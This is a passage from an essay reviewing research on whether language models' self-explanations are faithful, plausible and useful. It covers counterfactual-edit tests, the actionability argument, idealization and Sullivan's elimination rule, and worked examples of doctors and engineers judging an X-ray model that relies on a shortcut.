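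False concepts may also lead people to reject a correct answer, as someone might reject "tern" after looking for red legs and finding none. When the model had classified a sparrow correctly, each wrong concept lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by 28% among people with fixed boxes. People who could click showed no such decline. The difference between the two groups was statistically reliable, but the decline itself was not, so this is weak evidence.

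How much an explanation helps depends on what the person already knows, so a true explanation can score zero for helpfulness if its reader can already do the task well without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations offered little useful information that they didn't already have.

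### Words that people would also have picked

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared models' explanations of their own answers with people's judgments and with what the answers depended on. It tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The explanations mostly matched people's judgments but didn't fully follow the models' decision process.

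*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, makes such a comparison. Three smaller models classified 200 food recalls by type of hazard and 200 film review excerpts as positive or negative. The researchers then asked each model, in separate chats, for the words that had most influenced its answer and for a version of the text, edited as little as possible, that would change the answer.

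To measure plausibility, they calculated the correlation between the words a model chose and the words people had marked as important. They assessed faithfulness in two ways:

1. They compared the chosen words with three estimates of each word's importance, which they calculated from the model's internal activity.
2. They masked a fifth of the text at a time and asked the model again. If the explanation is faithful, masking the supposedly important words first should change the answer early, and masking them last should change it late.

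On food recalls, the chosen words tended to match the words people marked and one of the internal estimates. On film reviews, they matched people's markings to some extent but matched none of the internal estimates. Plausible explanations therefore did not always agree with the internal estimates.

The gap was smaller in the masking test, where the models' chosen words did no worse than the internal estimates. The words people had marked also did no worse, although those people were explaining the correct label rather than a model's answer. Randl and colleagues suggest that self-explanations pass the test because they imitate human judgment. For instance, in a recall notice about salmonella, a person would mark "salmonella", a model would name the same word when asked for a reason, and the model's answer may well depend on that word.

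Neither faithfulness test is decisive. The internal estimates often give weight to punctuation, so an explanation that disagrees with them isn't necessarily false. Masked text is also a strange input. One model assigned 92% of completely masked recalls to "foreign bodies", so some changes in its answers may reflect how it treats masks.

### Edits that the model can check

The edited texts are easier to test. Each implies that the model would answer differently after the changes, which researchers can check by giving the model the edited text. The 2024 paper reports how often the answer did change.

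| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

In some of the failures on food recalls, the Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold instead of replacing it, and Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues deal with this by having the model write several varied edits and keeping those that do change its answer. This took on average a sixteenth of the time that SHAP needed. They also give a formula for estimating the number of attempts required. As a rough guide, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

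1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reaching a 95% chance of success would take nine attempts at Llama's 29% success rate and 26 at Gemma 2B's 11%. Harder texts could take many more.

This filter tests the explanation's own claim, whereas STaR's checked only the answer. The claim is still a modest one, though. In one example, Llama turned a review's closing complaint into praise, which would change almost any sentiment classifier's answer. The edit gives little idea of which words in the original mattered, or why.

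### The argument for usefulness

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their *actionability*, or whether they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. The term comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026).

They argue that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models badly. A model may answer the same question differently at different times, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also keep its answer after someone deletes the relevant words, because it is relying on what it learned in training. They also argue that a faithful explanation can be too technical to use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, supports this, warning that users may find explanations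 opaque or arbitrary even when these accurately reflect the model's internal mechanism.

Their most interesting proposal is to treat a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check whether the patient has a fever without knowing what led the model to include it.

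Herrewijnen and colleagues still want explanations to be faithful. They write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness. This seems to conflict with their proposal, since an argument can be sound whatever caused someone to make it. The two views are compatible if they apply to different actions. A doctor who acts on evidence about the patient needs that evidence to be true, while one who acts because the model gave a particular answer also needs to know what the answer depended on.

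A convincing argument is risky because it can persuade people of a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations did so. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations made people much more confident but hardly better at predicting the model. The position paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether its proposed safeguards would prevent these problems.

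### Frictionless planes

A more ambitious defence of useful explanations is that science itself explains things with deliberate falsehoods. Physics students learn how a block slides down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. On a slope at angle θ, the block's acceleration is

g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures friction. At 30 degrees, the frictionless answer is 4.9 metres per second squared. On very slippery ice, with μ = 0.01, the true figure is 4.8, so ignoring friction shows clearly that the slope is what matters. On a rough plank with μ = 0.5, the true figure is 0.7, and the same falsehood would badly mislead anyone trying to understand the motion.

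Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an *idealization*. Some, including Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, hold that idealizations can increase people's understanding despite being false. On this view, being strictly untrue is not an objection to an explanation of a neural network. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of benign leakage is similar in that it accepts an incomplete list of concepts in return for a more useful model.

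In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) accepts that explanations of AI may idealize, but proposes a way to distinguish legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations. One example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This simplification distorted something that made a difference to the question people were asking, and put too much of the blame on farms. The modellers later removed it.

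Sullivan's test has four parts:

1. What is the explanation for, and is that purpose appropriate here?
2. Is there a justified method of simplifying that suits the purpose?
3. Can an experiment show that the simplification stays within that method's limits?
4. Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits?

For the second part, Sullivan mainly considers *minimalist idealization*, which keeps the few factors that made the difference and distorts only the others. One possible experiment for the third part is the elimination rule. Let X be all the features of an input and b the model's output. For every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the rule requires

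b(X − Y) = b(X)

If a black cap is supposedly the only feature that mattered in identifying a tern, deleting any other features should not change the answer. An explanation that listed every feature would always pass this test, so the minimalist ideal also requires the list to be as short as possible.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested this rule. The sufficiency score for highlighted words is close to such a test because it also deletes everything else, and the rule would have the same problem with strange inputs. Still, Sullivan sees a considerable risk that LIME and SHAP distort things that do matter. Other researchers had built models in which these methods failed to show the most important feature.

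The fourth part matters because physicists know that real planes have friction, but a loan applicant may have no idea what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a lender's model rejects someone mainly because of race, and the explanation given is that paying off some debt would reverse the decision. This may be good advice, but it hides the main reason. Sullivan would allow it if the applicant clearly understood that it was advice and not an account of why they were rejected.

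### A doctor with one diagnosis

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that the right criterion for an explanation depends partly on its goal, such as persuading doctors to use AI or helping engineers find faults. Persuasion is a poor goal for explanations given to doctors, who need to accept the AI's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones.

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and gives a cloudy patch in the right lung as its reason, but its answer depends on a mark that the hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner. Staff use that scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and these patients have pneumonia more often.

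The doctor can see that the explanation is false if the patch isn't there. If the patch is there, the explanation is true of the X-ray and may draw attention to real evidence. A doctor who judges that evidence independently and ignores the model's label can tolerate a false account of how the model reached that label. The radiologists who ranked REAL-X's selections judged evidence this way.

The false account becomes harmful when the doctor also counts the model's answer as evidence. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. If the answer were new information, a doctor who had put the chance of pneumonia at 50% could raise it to 80%. But this doctor has already taken into account that the patient is bedridden, so an answer that depends only on the scanner's mark adds nothing. The estimate should stay at 50%, but the explanation attributes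 the answer to the lung and so leads the doctor to count the same fact twice.

The doctor can tolerate other falsehoods. "Cloudy patch" may be a crude name for a complicated pattern of brightness, and the explanation may ignore hundreds of small influences, as long as they wouldn't have changed the answer for this patient. Being right for 95% of other patients doesn't make the explanation useful to the doctor if it is wrong for this one. The elimination rule suits the doctor because it applies to a single case.

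### An engineer looking for a faulty cue

An engineer who suspects that the model uses a shortcut can examine many X-rays, so it matters less whether each explanation is true. Suppose the scanner's mark determined the answer for 100 of 1,000 images. An attribution method highlights the mark in 60 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900, where the mark made no difference. The method misses 40 of the 100 affected images, and 45 of its 105 highlights are false.

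These explanations would be unsafe for the doctor, but the engineer would notice that the same corner keeps appearing. The engineer can then cover the mark in all 1,000 images and see which answers change. If the suspicion is wrong, the only loss is the time spent on one experiment. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, similarly value simplified models for teaching trained professionals what a complex system will decide and how it might fail.

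Sullivan suggests that, for this purpose, it could be enough for an explanation to pass a test such as elimination with a probability above some threshold. But it matters to the engineer which cases fail. A method that was right about the 900 unaffected images but gave "cloudy patch" for all 100 affected ones would be right 90% of the time and still hide the fault. The threshold has to apply to the cases where the faulty cue changed the result, and the engineer doesn't yet know which those are. One remedy is to plant a known mark in some training images, train a copy of the model on them, and check whether the explanations reveal the mark.

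A medically sound explanation is also no use to the engineer if it doesn't describe how the model reached its diagnosis. A cloudy patch may be excellent evidence of pneumonia, and a doctor could act on it, but if the model didn't use the patch, the engineer would look for the fault in the wrong part of the image. A doctor would find "the mark in the corner" an absurd reason for diagnosing pneumonia, so a hospital that chose its explanation method by asking doctors which explanations they found most convincing could easily reject the method that would have exposed the fault.
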